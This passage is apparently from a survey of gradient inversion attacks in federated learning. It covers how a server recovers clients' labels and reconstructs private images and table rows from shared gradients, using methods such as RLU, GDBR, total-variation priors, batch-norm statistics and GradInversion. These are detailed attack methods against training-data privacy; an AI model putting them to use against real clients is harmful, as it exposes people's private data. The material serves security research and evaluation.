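Images of class $j$ raise that class's bias because the model is not yet fully confident about them, and images of other classes lower it. In the partly trained example, every $S_{n,j}$ is 0.02. For class 1, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.06 − 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.004, which is the gradient of −0.004 with its sign reversed. The equations always add up to 0 = 0, so one of them is redundant and the constraint on the total is needed.

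The counts are sensitive to the auxiliary data. A model is often more confident on images it has trained on than on new ones, so auxiliary images can give a wrong estimate. If they gave 0.04 instead of 0.02 in the same example, the counts would come out as 2.75, 1.25, 3.25 and 2.75. These round to 3, 1, 3 and 3, so one label in ten would be wrong.

When the client trains for several local epochs, its model changes between steps, and the server has only the first and last versions. In Chen and Vikalo's equations, each epoch uses one freshly drawn batch, so ten epochs are ten training steps. The server first guesses the class counts in a typical batch. From this guess it calculates how the bias should change in the first step, how that change would shift the mean of the logits, and what the erroneous confidence would then be. It repeats the calculation for each step until it has a prediction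 for the final model, which it checks against the model the client sent. If the predicted erroneous confidence for a class is too low, the server raises its guess for that class, and if too high, lowers it. Five rounds of correction were enough in the tests.

#### How well RLU works

On untrained models with one local epoch, RLU recovered every label in seven of eight test settings and 99.6% of labels in the eighth. The settings covered four image datasets and several activation functions. iLRG recovered between 93.6% and 100%. LLG, which Chen and Vikalo supplied with the same auxiliary data, recovered 98.4% of the labels on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with ReLU, but only 6.3% with tanh, whose outputs can be negative.

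After ten local epochs on CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 network, ReLU and batches of 64, RLU recovered 94.6% of the labels, LLG 87.5%, the method of Geng and colleagues 86.6%, and iLRG 71.7%. RLU and iLRG were almost equally good at finding which classes were present (84.5% and 84.3%), so RLU's advantage over iLRG came from counting the labels in each class more accurately.

Such accuracy figures should be compared with what an attacker could achieve by guessing. If a client draws 64 images at random from ten equally common classes, an attacker who ignores the gradient and guesses six or seven images per class will get about 85% of the labels right on average. Wainakh and colleagues included a guess of this kind in their tests as a baseline. High accuracy on balanced batches with few classes is therefore weak evidence of a leak, and tests on uneven data are more informative.

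Chen and Vikalo ran such a test by dividing CIFAR-10 among ten clients with varying degrees of imbalance. A parameter α controls the division, and smaller values give each client a more lopsided mixture of classes. The table gives the share of labels recovered after ten local epochs:

| Method | α = 0.05 (very uneven) | α = 0.5 | α = 5 (nearly even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLG with auxiliary data | 76.6% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
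| Geng and colleagues, with auxiliary data | 74.7% | 86.7% | 94.4% |
| iLRG | 44.9% | 71.5% | 82.0% |
| RLU | 96.1% | 94.4% | 93.1% |

RLU is the only method that does not get worse as the data become more uneven. It is slightly behind two of the older methods on nearly even data, so its advantage is largest on uneven data, where guessing works worst.

Every method loses accuracy as the model trains. RLU recovered about 80% of the labels when the model's accuracy was 80%. When the model reached 90% training accuracy, RLU recovered 75.6% on SVHN, 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100, and iLRG trailed it by 16.3, 17.3 and 23.9 percentage points. (The paper's text attributes the RLU figures to iLRG, but the 17.3-point gap would then put RLU above 100% on CIFAR-10.) RLU still recovers most of the labels even though the gradient is small, but it would get roughly 11 to 18 wrong in a batch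 of 64.

The auxiliary dataset can be small. Chen and Vikalo normally used 100 images per class, and reducing this to five lowered their results by at most 3.1 percentage points. In a hospital network, however, an attacker would need labelled patient records of the right kind to get even five images per class, and the tests used standard public datasets.

Momentum in the client's optimiser can also make labels harder to recover. Each step repeats part of the previous one, so early batches affect the final update more than late ones. At a momentum of 0.9 over ten steps, the first batch counts about 6.5 times as much as the last. On SVHN, this reduced iLRG's label recovery to 11.4%, while RLU, which includes the unequal batch weights in its equations, recovered 91.6%. RLU's correction requires the server to know the momentum setting.

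### Soft labels

Label smoothing and mixup break the sign rule, but counting still works under mild smoothing. The formula then returns the total label weight for each class. If smoothing spreads a tenth of each label evenly over the four classes, the counts 3, 0, 4 and 3 become 2.95, 0.25, 3.85 and 2.95, which round back to the original counts. Mixup gives arbitrary fractions, so rounding does not help.

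For a single image, the method of Wang and colleagues comes down to finding one unknown number, the scale of the features. An image with one feature, of true value 1, shows what this involves. Suppose the last layer has no bias, the model predicts (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and the smoothed label is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The gradient is then (0.05, −0.2, 0.15). Three of the feature values that the attacker might try give these labels:

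| Feature value tried | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.071, 0.884, 0.045) |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
| 1.5 | (0.011, 0.962, 0.027) |

All three produce the same gradient, but only the second has equal values outside the largest entry, as a smoothed label must. Wang and colleagues therefore search for the scale at which the variance of the remaining entries is zero. For mixup, they leave out the two largest entries. An attacker who does not know which technique the client used cannot tell which entries to leave out.

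The search is easy on most untrained networks, where the first minimum the optimiser reaches is usually the right one. On a trained ResNet-18, the optimiser could stop at a scale of 2.24 when the correct value was 4.27. In such cases Wang and colleagues switch to particle swarm optimisation, which tries many values at once instead of following the slope. Accuracy exceeded 95% in most of their tests, on both trained and untrained networks. The exceptions were on an untrained AlexNet, with 94.6% for smoothed labels and 88.3% for mixup on a dataset of flower photographs. These results are for one image at a time, and the scale is no longer a single unknown when several images share a gradient.

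### When the client encrypts the last layer

Every method so far uses the gradient of the last layer, so a client might hide just that layer. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted updates without reading them, but encrypting a whole model is slow. Several systems therefore encrypt only the most sensitive parts, often the last layer.

Zhang and Chow's *GDBR* recovers the counts from an earlier layer. In the layer just before the last one, a neuron computes $z = w \cdot x$, and its weight gradient is $c\,x$, where $c$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$. Multiplying the weight gradient by the weights entry by entry and summing gives $c\,z$. If the neuron is active, ReLU leaves $z$ unchanged, so dividing by the neuron's output gives $c$. The attacker does not know the outputs for the client's images and uses the average output over 1,000 auxiliary images instead.

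This gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the features entering the last layer, which equal $W^\top(p - y)$, where $W$ holds the last layer's weights. The server knows $W$ in the first round because it sent the initial model. If the layer has at least as many features as classes, the server can solve for the average of $p - y$, which is the missing bias gradient $g$. The counting formula then gives the labels, with the probabilities again estimated from auxiliary images.

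Zhang and Chow score the recovered labels by dividing the number of correct ones by the size of the union of the recovered and true lists. This is stricter than the percentage of correct labels, so a batch with 90% of its labels right scores 82%. On random batches of 64 images, the scores were 80.7% for MNIST, 84.1% for CIFAR-10 and 95.2% for ImageNet. Guessing equal counts would score about 74% on a balanced batch from ten classes, so the MNIST result is only a modest improvement. The ImageNet result is much stronger because, with 1,000 classes, guessing would get almost no labels right. On MNIST batches containing a single class, the attack scored 86.3%, while guessing equal counts would score about 5%.

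The attack also worked when random noise replaced the auxiliary images, scoring 92% on ImageNet. It was weaker on a small vision transformer, where it scored between 54% and 65% on batches of 64. If those batches were balanced, guessing would have scored higher. Several local steps also reduced accuracy. With four steps, accuracy stayed above 60% on MNIST but fell to between 10% and 26% on SVHN.

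Zhang and Chow describe the server as semi-honest, but in their convolutional networks it replaces the final pooling layer with a convolution that makes the calculation possible, and it can choose initial weights that suit the attack. Geiping and colleagues' definition of an honest-but-curious server rules out changing the architecture. Encrypting the last layer hides its weights after the first round, so the attack is mainly a threat at the start of training, when models leak labels most readily anyway.

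Secure aggregation is a different protection that gives the server only the sum of many clients' updates. The counting formula can at best recover the label counts for the whole group from that sum. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) tries to recover individual clients' labels from aggregated gradients. It also identifies the unknown logits as the main difficulty with a single client's batch.

### What correct labels add to the images

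Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, compared two attackers on a single batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. One knew the labels, and the other had to reconstruct them together with the images. Huang, Gupta and colleagues judged the results by eye, and the second attacker's images were worse. They intended this as a worst case for the attacker, since a real one could first recover at least some of the labels from the gradient.

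Geng and colleagues compared their attack with that of Yin and colleagues, which cannot count repeated labels, on ImageNet batches of 16. Without repeats, the two attacks produced images of equal quality (20.0 dB). When one label appeared twice, Yin and colleagues' attack fell to 10.6 dB, while Geng and colleagues' attack, with the correct labels, reached 19.1 dB. Most of this 8.5 dB gap is probably due to the one wrong label, because the attacks performed equally well without repeats.

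Correct labels did not fully solve the problem of repeats. Geng and colleagues' attack dropped to 13.6 dB when every label appeared twice and to 12.2 dB when every label appeared four times. Images with the same label came out as blends of one another. This is probably because images of different classes leave their features mostly in different rows of the last layer's gradient, whereas the features of images of the same class are summed in one row. An attacker who knows that the batch contains two dogs still does not know how to divide that sum between them.

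Ma and colleagues found that adding iLRG's labels to existing attacks raised PSNR by 6 to 7 dB on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Chen and Vikalo also reported higher PSNR and lower LPIPS on batches of nine CIFAR-10 images when they fixed the labels with RLU. Their baseline was a version of Geiping and colleagues' attack that searches for labels and images together, and they showed the best batches. Huang and colleagues describe the original attack as assuming known labels, so the comparison measures the benefit of having labels and does not show an improvement on the published attack. Wang and colleagues concluded that the soft labels they recovered gave images as good as those from an attacker who knew the labels.

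## Smoothness and pixel-range priors

Even with the right labels, many images can fit the same gradient. The simplest way to choose among them is to assume that the client's images look like photographs. In a photograph, most pixels are close in brightness and colour to their neighbours, and every pixel value lies within a fixed range. The server can use these facts without any extra information from the client, as long as it knows that the data are photographs.

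### Total variation

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If $x_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, then

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\big).$$

Three patches of 2 × 2 pixels show how it behaves. The last column uses squared differences instead of absolute ones.

| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | TV | With squares |
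|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.98 |
| Vertical edge | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |

The noisy patch has horizontal differences of 0.8 and 0.6 and vertical differences of 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 2.8. The edge scores lower because its two vertical differences are zero.

A TV penalty pushes an attack to change pixels in ways that lower this sum. Raising the 0.1 pixel in the noisy patch by 0.05 lowers TV by 0.1, because both of its neighbours are brighter. To get the same reduction from the edge, the attack must raise both pixels in the left column. The penalty therefore removes noise first, but it also lowers the contrast of a clean edge, and only the gradient-matching term counteracts this.

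Geiping and colleagues took the idea from image denoising, where Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi had introduced it in 1992. Denoising finds an image $x$ that has low TV and stays close to a noisy picture $y$, for example by minimising $\sum (x-y)^2 + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x)$. Suppose $y$ shows a bright square, $k$ pixels wide, on a large dark background. Darkening the square by $t$ lowers TV by $4kt$, because its border is $4k$ pixels long, and adds $k^2t^2$ to the squared error. The total is smallest when $t = 2\lambda/k$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a single bright pixel loses 0.2 of its brightness, while a square ten pixels wide loses only 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, the large square loses 0.2, and details one or two pixels wide, including fine texture, disappear.

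TV also does nothing to keep edges sharp. The row (0, 0, 1, 1) and the blurred row (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) both have a TV of 1. The squared version, which *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) gives as its TV formula, is lower for the blurred row (0.33 against 1). It is even slightly higher for the clean edge in the table than for the noise.

Balunović and colleagues use TV to approximate the prior probability $p(x)$ in their Bayesian attack, and note that a neural network trained to estimate this probability could be used instead. TV is a crude estimate because it gives a blank image the highest probability.

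### Valid range and pixel size

Geiping and colleagues also restrict the search to images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. After each step, an attacker can reset any pixel that has left this range. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) still does this. In the earlier two-pixel example, this restriction alone excluded the false answer (−0.2, −0.3).

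Geng and colleagues turn the pixel range into two penalties. The first is the distance between the image and a copy with its out-of-range pixels reset to 0 or 1. The second is the distance between the image and a copy stretched so that its darkest value is 0 and its brightest is 1. For the pixels (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the first penalty is zero, but the second is 0.42 because the stretched copy is (0, 0.5, 1). The second penalty is based on the assumption that every image uses the full range, which is false for a foggy or underexposed photograph.

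Attacks also use an L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the pixel values. *GI-SMN* (2024) describes it as limiting the range over which an image can vary. The penalty pulls every pixel towards zero, which is black if pixels run from 0 to 1.

Geng and colleagues tested these terms on LeNet, a small convolutional network. With TV alone, the reconstructions averaged 22.09 dB. Adding either range penalty, which encodes only the rule that pixels lie between 0 and 1, raised the average to 22.72 dB, and using both gave no further gain. Adding the L2 penalty to TV instead lowered it to 21.97 dB. Every run included TV, so the test does not show how much TV itself contributed.

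### How much TV adds

Geiping and colleagues ran their attack with and without total variation (TV) on ten CIFAR-10 images and a trained ResNet-18. The average PSNR was 20.12 dB with TV and 19.96 dB without it. The 0.16 dB gain corresponds to about 4% lower mean squared error. The standard errors were 1.02 and 0.75 dB, so ten images are too few to establish that the gain is real. By comparison, using the cosine distance raised the average by about 5 dB.

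They describe the benefit of TV as small and set its weight to zero in one of their main comparisons, on an untrained residual network. Later papers have often given TV more credit. Geng and colleagues write that it dramatically improves the recovery of large images, and Valadi and colleagues attribute the attack's substantial gains to it. The ablation suggests that, at least on CIFAR-10, the gains come from the cosine distance and the choice of optimiser instead.

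### Larger images and batches

TV is likely to matter more on harder problems. A larger batch adds unknown pixels without adding gradient entries, but TV supplies almost two terms for every pixel value, one for each pair of neighbouring values. That gives 5,952 terms for a CIFAR-10 image and eight times as many for a batch of eight. Higher-resolution photographs also fit the smoothness assumption better, because neighbouring pixels lie closer together in the scene. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) notes that gradient matching alone may not produce a natural image.

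The clearest measurement comes from a different kind of attack. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) targets a network whose first layer is fully connected, so that each row of that layer's gradient is a weighted mixture of the images in the batch. The attack searches for the weights that separate these mixtures into images. For 32 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, it has to find 1,024 weights instead of 393,216 pixel values.

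TV helps here because a mixture of two photographs has more edges than either one. For example, the vertical edge from the table and a horizontal edge, (0, 0) above (1, 1), each have a TV of 2. Adding them and rescaling the result to the same overall contrast gives a patch with a TV of 2.83, so the penalty favours the separated images.

Removing TV worsened the attack's LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.368 on a batch of 32, even after Kariyappa and colleagues retuned the other settings. Only the term that keeps the recovered images different from one another mattered more. Their main results give 0.164 for the same network, dataset and batch size, so the ablation probably used different images, but the loss from removing TV is much larger than this discrepancy. The result does not carry over directly to gradient matching, because every candidate in this attack is already a mixture of the client's real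 images. TV is therefore used only to select among those mixtures, rather than among all possible images as in gradient matching.

For gradient matching itself, the evidence is weaker. Yin and colleagues found an immediate improvement on batches of eight ImageNet photographs, but they added TV together with an L2 penalty and a batch-normalisation term. Geiping and colleagues used the same TV weight, 0.0001, for a single image and for a batch of eight on the same untrained network, which does not suggest that larger batches need more smoothing.

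### Choosing the weight

The earlier two-pixel example, with its true input of (0.2, 0.3), shows how sensitive the result can be to the TV weight. With two pixels, TV is just the difference between them. Minimising the squared gradient distance plus $\lambda$ times TV gives:

| TV weight | Best guess | Squared gradient distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0 |
| 0.001 | (0.207, 0.278) | 0.000014 |
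| 0.0045 or more | (0.224, 0.224) | 0.0002 |

A weight of 0.001 removes more than a quarter of the contrast, and a weight of 0.0045 removes all of it. Such small weights are enough because the gradient distances in this example are also tiny.

Published smoothness weights are hard to compare. Geng and colleagues use 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet. On one fully connected network, Bouros and Liavas use 3.1 for the attack of Kariyappa and colleagues, 0.001 for that of Geiping and colleagues and 0.0001 for their own. The gradient terms are on different scales, since the cosine distance never exceeds 2 and a sum of Euclidean distances has no upper limit. Some formulas also average the pixel differences while others add them up, so on a CIFAR-10 image a weight suited to the average would be about 3,000 times too strong for the sum.

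A real attacker has to choose the prior's weight without seeing the original image, but researchers can use the original to tune it. Valadi and colleagues search weights from 0.000001 to 0.1 and keep the one that gives the best SSIM against the true image, confirmed by eye. This suits their aim of showing that attacks fail even under favourable conditions, but it overstates what a real attacker could do.

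A real server can tune the weight on the prior before attacking a client. It has the model, so it can compute gradients from its own images, attack them with different weights and keep the one that works best. Kariyappa and colleagues do this with one separate batch, trying values from 0.00001 to 10. This tuning is only useful if the server's images resemble the client's, so Kariyappa and colleagues list that batch as the one exception to their assumption that the attacker has no such data.

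The server can also check how well each result matches the client's gradient. If the match gets much worse as the weight rises, the penalty is overriding the gradient, as in the last row of the table. A good match says less about whether the image is correct, because many images may match equally well. *GI-SMN* adds that penalties can steer the search towards a poor solution early on, and it varies the loss on a schedule during the run.

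Geiping and colleagues adjust the weight for each scenario and warn that an attack's failure with its default settings does not prove that a system is safe.

### Data that are not photographs

TV assumes natural images, which *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* identifies as its limitation. *MAGIA* (2025) nevertheless applies it to handwritten characters as well as photographs, in batches of 40. Handwriting has large flat areas, which suit the prior, but its strokes are thin. In the denoising example, a long line one pixel wide loses $\lambda$ of its brightness, five times as much as the square ten pixels wide.

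Small text in a photograph is at similar risk. One of Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet reconstructions shows an ambulance without the writing on its side. TV may not be the cause, since the gradient may not have determined such fine detail, but a smoothness penalty cannot recover it.

Medical scans are often smooth, but the part that matters may be a spot a few pixels wide, which total variation (TV) penalises as if it were noise. Valadi and colleagues observe that a well-known attack on medical images relies heavily on structural knowledge specific to medical imaging, which does not transfer readily to natural images.

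For convolutional networks, Kariyappa and colleagues first recover the features that enter the fully connected layer. Neighbouring entries in a list of features are not expected to be similar, so their attack replaces TV with priors based on two facts about ReLU outputs, which are never negative and are mostly zero. Bouros and Liavas do the same. Kariyappa and colleagues use TV in a second stage, when they turn the features back into images.

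Smoothness priors don't suit tables of personal records, because nothing makes the value in the "age" column resemble the value in the "race" column. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses the structure of the table instead. A column with fixed categories enters the network in one-hot form, as a class label does. The attack passes its guess for each such column through a softmax, which ensures that the guess is a valid set of probabilities, much as the range limit keeps pixel values valid.

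The attack also runs many times from different random starts, matches up the recovered records and takes the median of each entry. With batches of 32, it recovered between 70.8% and 84.9% of the data, depending on the dataset, 12.7 to 14.5 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Reconstructed rows of a table are harder to judge than reconstructed pictures, since almost any row looks plausible. Vero and colleagues measure how closely repeated runs of the attack agree. In their illustration, the runs agree on a person's sex and age, which are correct, and disagree on race, which is wrong. At a batch size of 128, they used this check to pick out a quarter of the data with more than 90% accuracy.

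### A clean picture is not proof of a leak

Total variation (TV) makes the appearance of a reconstructed image misleading, because it removes noise from any picture, whether or not the gradient carries information about the content. Valadi and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in some of their reconstructions to TV, and they leave it out when they test whether a gradient points towards the true image.

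Editing images after the attack can have a similar effect. Some of Bouros and Liavas's reconstructions from noisy gradients looked washed out, with nearly all pixel values in one batch between 0.211 and 0.756. Stretching the values to the full range improved the LPIPS of the best image per batch for every method they tried it on. They point out that this step recovers no further information from the gradient.

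A natural-looking reconstruction can still be inaccurate. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) shows an ImageNet photograph of two dogs that Geiping and colleagues' attack reconstructed with three. A smoothness prior cannot rule out the extra dog, because a picture of three dogs can be as smooth as a picture of two.

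## Matching batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation (BN) layers, which compute the mean and variance of each feature they normalise. These statistics describe the images in far more detail than a smoothness prior does, and an attacker who knows them can search for images that produce the same values.

### What a BN layer computes

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs, one for every position in the image. This grid is a channel, and a layer with 64 filters has 64 of them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), who introduced BN in *Batch Normalization* to make deep networks train faster, treat each channel separately and pool its outputs over all positions and all images in the batch. For $n$ pooled outputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the layer computes

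$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each result by one learned number and adds another, so that the network can undo the rescaling where that helps.

In training mode, a batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running statistics, which are moving averages of these values updated with each batch. In inference mode it uses the running statistics instead, so the output for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

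The two modes leave different traces in the gradient. Suppose a filter simply copies the pixels, and the stored mean and variance are 0.3 and 0.04. Two images of two pixels each then give:

| Image | Mean | Variance | Output in training mode | Output in inference mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.01 | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.16 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |

If the first convolution feeds straight into a BN layer, the gradient in training mode contains almost no information about the batch's overall brightness and contrast. Brightening the whole batch adds a constant to each filter's outputs, which BN subtracts, and raising the contrast multiplies them by a number, which BN divides out. The original and altered batches are therefore identical after the first BN layer, and the gradients of the first filters and all later layers are the same for both. As a result,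 a total variation (TV) penalty can fade the whole batch towards grey without making the gradient match any worse.

The batch statistics supply the missing information. An attacker who has worked out the normalised outputs (−1, 1) and knows that the mean is 0.3 and the variance 0.01 can multiply them by 0.1, add 0.3 and recover (0.2, 0.4).

According to Valadi and colleagues, clients in training mode are harder to attack because normalisation depends on the current input, which makes the gradient a more complicated function of the image. With fixed statistics, normalisation is only a multiplication and an addition.

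### The BN term

BN layers appear throughout a network, so their statistics describe images at several levels. Channels near the input typically respond to edges or patches of colour, and deeper channels to textures or parts of objects. A channel's mean measures how strongly its pattern occurs in the batch, and its variance measures how much that strength varies.

The regularisation term adds up the differences between the guess's statistics and a set of reference statistics over all BN layers $l$:

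$$R_{\text{BN}}(x) = \sum_l \big\|\mu_l(x)-\mu_l^{\text{ref}}\big\|_2 + \sum_l \big\|\sigma_l^2(x)-(\sigma_l^{\text{ref}})^2\big\|_2.$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the vectors of channel means and variances in layer $l$ when the guess $x$ passes through the network. The double bars denote Euclidean distance.

The three patches used earlier to illustrate TV also show what the batch-normalisation term adds. If a filter subtracts the left pixel from the right one in each row, and the client's image is the vertical edge, the reference mean is 1 and the reference variance is 0.

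| Patch | Filter outputs | Mean | Variance | TV | BN term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.8 | 1.39 |
| Vertical edge | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

TV is lowest for the flat patch, which is wrong, while the BN term is lowest for the correct one.

The statistics alone are far from enough to determine the images. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 BN channels, which give 53,120 means and variances regardless of batch size, while eight ImageNet photographs have about 1.2 million pixel values. Pooling over the batch also mixes the images together, so different batches can have the same statistics. For example, a batch containing the edge and the flat patch has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and so does a batch of two patches that each have the edge in only one row.

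### DeepInversion: images without a gradient

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) designed the BN term in *Dreaming to Distill* to help train a new network to imitate an existing one when the original training data were unavailable, not for attacks. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from random noise, chooses a class such as "volcano", and adjusts the pixels until the existing network assigns the image to that class. TV, an L2 penalty on large pixel values and the BN term keep the image realistic. The reference statistics are the running statistics stored in the model, so the method needs only the model.

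DeepInversion adds the BN term to the objective of an older method, DeepDream, so comparing the two isolates the term's contribution. Both can make images that the original ResNet-50 always classifies correctly. Yin and colleagues found that a different network, VGG-11, put 80.1% of DeepInversion's images in the intended class but only 6.7% of DeepDream's. On CIFAR-10, a new network trained only on DeepDream images reached 30.0% accuracy, while one trained only on DeepInversion images reached 91.4%, against 95.4% for the original. However, the generated images resemble one another in colour and background.

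DeepInversion never uses a client's gradient, so its images show only what the training data look like in general. Even this general information can be sensitive, because in federated learning the running statistics come from the clients' data. Kariyappa and colleagues cite this kind of leak from the model itself as a reason to question whether networks with BN layers should be trained on private data at all.

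### GradInversion

Two years later, Yin and colleagues combined the BN term with gradient matching in an attack named GradInversion. It has five steps:

1. Recover the labels from the last layer's gradient with the minimum rule.
2. Fill a dummy batch with random noise.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between the dummy gradient and the client's gradient in each layer, and add TV, the L2 penalty and the BN term, each with its own weight.
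4. Adjust the pixels to reduce this total, and add a little random noise so that the search keeps exploring.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20,000 iterations on eight copies of the batch that started from different noise, while pulling the copies towards a common average.

The Euclidean distance worked better here, although Geiping and colleagues had found the cosine distance much better on CIFAR-10. Runs that minimised the Euclidean distance even ended with a smaller cosine distance (0.110) than runs that minimised the cosine distance (0.139). The two tests used different networks, image sizes and batch sizes, so an attacker would have to try both distances.

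### Why several runs have to agree

Yin and colleagues noticed that runs from different random starts recovered similar content, but scattered around its true position. This happens because each filter's gradient is a sum over all positions, so moving a dog a few pixels in the image hardly changes it.

The priors do not determine position either. Suppose a row of five pixels has a single bright one, and is either (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right gives (1, −1, 0, 0) for the first row and (0, 0, 1, −1) for the second. Both outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and both rows have a TV of 2. Only secondary effects, such as those at the borders of the image, favour one position over another.

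GradInversion therefore adds a penalty on the distance between each copy and a consensus image. The simplest consensus is the pixel-by-pixel average of all the copies. In the example this gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is two dim spots instead of one bright one. The full attack lines the copies up first:

1. After 5,000 iterations, when objects have begun to appear, it averages the copies.
2. It uses an image-alignment program, RANSAC-Flow, to shift and warp each copy onto that average.
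3. It averages the aligned copies, and this becomes the consensus.
4. It updates the consensus every 100 iterations.

Agreement between runs is useful only if their errors differ. For example, if every run omits a bird from the background, the consensus will omit it too. The technique is still in use. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* applies the plain average, without alignment, to vision transformers that clients fine-tune through small added matrices.

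### What each term contributed

Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time, using a ResNet-50 and a batch of eight ImageNet photographs. They aligned each reconstruction with the original before computing PSNR.

| Objective | LPIPS (lower is closer) | PSNR | Distance from the client's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the starting point | 1.351 | 9.96 dB | 8.63 |
| Gradient matching only | 0.919 | 10.75 dB | 4.19 |
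| Plus TV, L2 and BN terms | 0.655 | 12.06 dB | 3.21 |
| Plus plain average of the copies | 0.578 | 12.26 dB | 2.92 |
| Plus alignment | 0.484 | 12.93 dB | 2.69 |

The gradient accounts for half of the total improvement in LPIPS. The last column is the most informative because it shows that the gradient match improved with every added term. A prior that only made pictures look better would normally worsen that match, so the priors also helped the optimiser find better solutions.

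The reconstructions are still far from exact. A PSNR of 12.93 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 23% of the full brightness range. The test adds the TV, L2 and BN terms at the same time, so it does not show how much of the drop from 0.919 to 0.655 came from the BN statistics.

The choice of network mattered about as much as the agreement between runs. The main results come from a ResNet-50 whose features were trained without labels using MoCo v2. The full attack's LPIPS was 0.484 on this network, 0.584 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.693 on a ResNet-18. Yin and colleagues conclude that stronger feature extractors leak more. This need not conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that better-trained models are harder to attack, because the MoCo network is the less accurate classifier of the two ResNet-50s, at 71.0% against 76.1%.

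### Comparison with other attacks

Yin and colleagues also ran four other methods on ImageNet batches of eight:

| Method | Uses the client's gradient | BN statistics | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | yes | none | 1.319 | 10.25 dB |
| Geiping and colleagues | yes | none | 0.749 | 11.70 dB |
| DeepInversion | no | running | 0.728 | 10.13 dB |
| Search in BigGAN, a generative model | yes | none | 0.722 | 10.15 dB |
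| GradInversion | yes | exact, from the private batch | 0.484 | 12.93 dB |

DeepInversion, which ignores the gradient, has a slightly better LPIPS than Geiping and colleagues' attack, so any realistic picture of the right class can score fairly well on LPIPS. By PSNR, DeepInversion is barely better than noise, while Geiping and colleagues' attack is clearly better. GradInversion scores best on both measures, so its advantage is not just that its images look realistic.

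GradInversion also had information that the competing methods lacked. Its main results assume that the client sends the exact means and variances of its private batch along with the gradient, as some distributed systems require. With the network's running statistics instead, GradInversion did noticeably worse, though it still had the best LPIPS.

### Batches of 48

Memory on a single graphics card limited the attack to 48 images at a time. To measure how much it recovered at that size, Yin and colleagues searched the dataset for the photograph most similar to each reconstruction, comparing features inside a neural network. The score is the share of reconstructions whose closest match was the client's actual photograph.

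At batch size 48 the score was about 28%, or roughly 67 of the 240 images tested. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so picking at random within the correct class would succeed 2% of the time. The score is better evidence of a leak than LPIPS, because a generic picture of the right class would not match one particular photograph so often. The test requires the original to be among the candidates, which a real attacker could not count on.

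Some images are much more exposed than others. When Yin and colleagues picked the image with the largest gradient in each class, the share they could identify at batch size 48 nearly doubled. An image with a large gradient strongly influences the batch's average gradient.

A diver was missing from one reconstruction and a bird from another. Text and numbers were blurred. Human faces had eyes, a nose and a mouth, but in the wrong places. Yin and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet containing few faces and to the fact that the classifier can work without them.

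### BN-based attacks since 2021

The strongest later results come from vision transformers, which split an image into patches, process them with attention and have no BN layers. GradInversion works poorly on them, with an LPIPS of 0.708 on the common ViT-B/16 model. *GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) passes the guess through a separate ResNet-50 and matches its statistics to the running statistics stored in that network's BN layers. On ImageNet batches of eight, it reached an LPIPS of 0.295 and a PSNR of 15.5 dB, both better than GradInversion's results on a ResNet-50.

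Their ablation separates the BN term from TV and L2, which every run included:

| Objective | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching and agreement between runs | 0.498 | 11.43 dB |
| Plus BN term from the start | 0.504 | 11.29 dB |
| BN term only in the second half | 0.412 | 13.40 dB |
| Plus a penalty on jumps between patches | 0.295 | 15.52 dB |

The BN term did not help when used from the start, but it did help once the gradient had shaped the image for 60,000 iterations. After that point, the attack also halved the weight on the gradient. The final penalty, which favours smooth joins between neighbouring patches, mattered even more because patches can end up in the wrong order.

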